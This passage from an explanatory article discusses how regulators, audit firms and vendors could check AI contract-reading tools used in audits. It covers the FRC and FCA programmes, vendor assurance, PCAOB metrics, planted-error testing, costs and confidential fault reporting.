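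The sandbox doesn't verify tools, however. The FRC's *Sandbox* web page says the regulator won't review the technology in technical detail or approve it. Under the terms of engagement in the FRC's *Audit Tech and AI Sandbox* (2026), a firm can expect three 90-minute meetings over three to four months, which is enough time to check at most 27 of the contract reader's sheets.

The firm's vendor can attend if the FRC agrees and the vendor accepts the same terms. The FRC may publish anonymised findings, which could help firms that didn't take part. But it can also share what it learns with its own supervisors, which may make a firm reluctant to admit that its tool has a serious fault.

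Another British regulator seems to offer more technical help. The FCA, which regulates how financial companies treat their customers, runs a programme called AI Live Testing with Advai, which specialises in automated AI assurance. The eight firms in the programme's second group include Barclays, Experian and UBS. An audit regulator could also bring in specialists to test a contract reader, but the specialists would need auditors to help them decide which answers are right.

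Outside assurance could also cover the vendors. Accountants already report on the controls at businesses such as payroll providers, so that each customer's auditor doesn't have to inspect the provider separately. They could similarly confirm that an AI vendor tests every update and notifies customers. Confirming that the contract reader is accurate would be much harder, because its accuracy depends on whose contracts it reads. The report might also describe a version that the vendor has since replaced.

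RPC reports ICAEW's concern that independent assurance over third-party products may be difficult because the market is so new. One problem is finding a suitable assessor. The Big Four have the audit expertise, but they build their own AI tools, so a vendor may not want to show them how its product works. A specialist testing company has less of a conflict of interest but may not know what counts as sufficient audit evidence.

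In the United States, the PCAOB is researching performance metrics for firms and individual audits. Its staff plan to ask firms which measures of audit quality they already use, and to ask investors and audit committees which ones they would find useful. They will also consider how inspectors could use the metrics. The PCAOB adopted an earlier set in 2024, including metrics on partners' involvement, workload and training, but withdrew it in 2025 before the SEC approved it.

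The project's description doesn't mention metrics for AI tools. Useful ones might include the share of planted errors that reviewers catch, the share of AI outputs that a person opens, and the time between the first report of a fault and its correction. But a firm could raise its detection rate by planting obvious errors, and a firm that looked harder for faults would report more of them. Detection rates would be comparable only if firms used planted errors of equal difficulty, so the profession or the regulator has a good reason to supply them.

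### Cost, secrecy and lawsuits

Owning the checks takes far less time than reading everything. Suppose a large firm uses the contract reader on 500 audits. It spends 499 hours on a central test, and on each audit people check 59 random sheets and eight planted ones. At ten minutes a sheet, this takes about 6,100 hours, while reading all 5 million sheets would take about 833,000. The firm would also have to pay for software, specialists and following up the errors, but the total cost would probably still be a small fraction of the cost of reading everything.

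Secret tests could be unfair to vendors. If the profession's answer key contains a mistake, a good tool may fail without its maker learning why. To address this, the profession could publish its methods, let an independent expert hear complaints, and release each set of questions after replacing it. Vendors could then find mistakes in old tests without seeing the new ones.

Someone also has to check the systems that check the AI. If another AI model did this, it would need checking too. Recalculation and planted errors help because people can establish the right answer without asking an AI. Neither method helps much with questions experts disagree on, such as how to value an unusual service agreement.

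Fear of lawsuits may be the biggest obstacle to pooled error reports. A firm that reports a fault creates a document that investors' lawyers could later use against it. The US reduced a similar fear in aviation by having NASA, which doesn't police pilots or airlines, run a confidential system for reporting flight safety problems. Pilots who report promptly can also avoid some penalties for unintentional violations. An audit version would need similar protection for early reports, but it shouldn't let a firm keep quiet about accounts it now knows are materially wrong.
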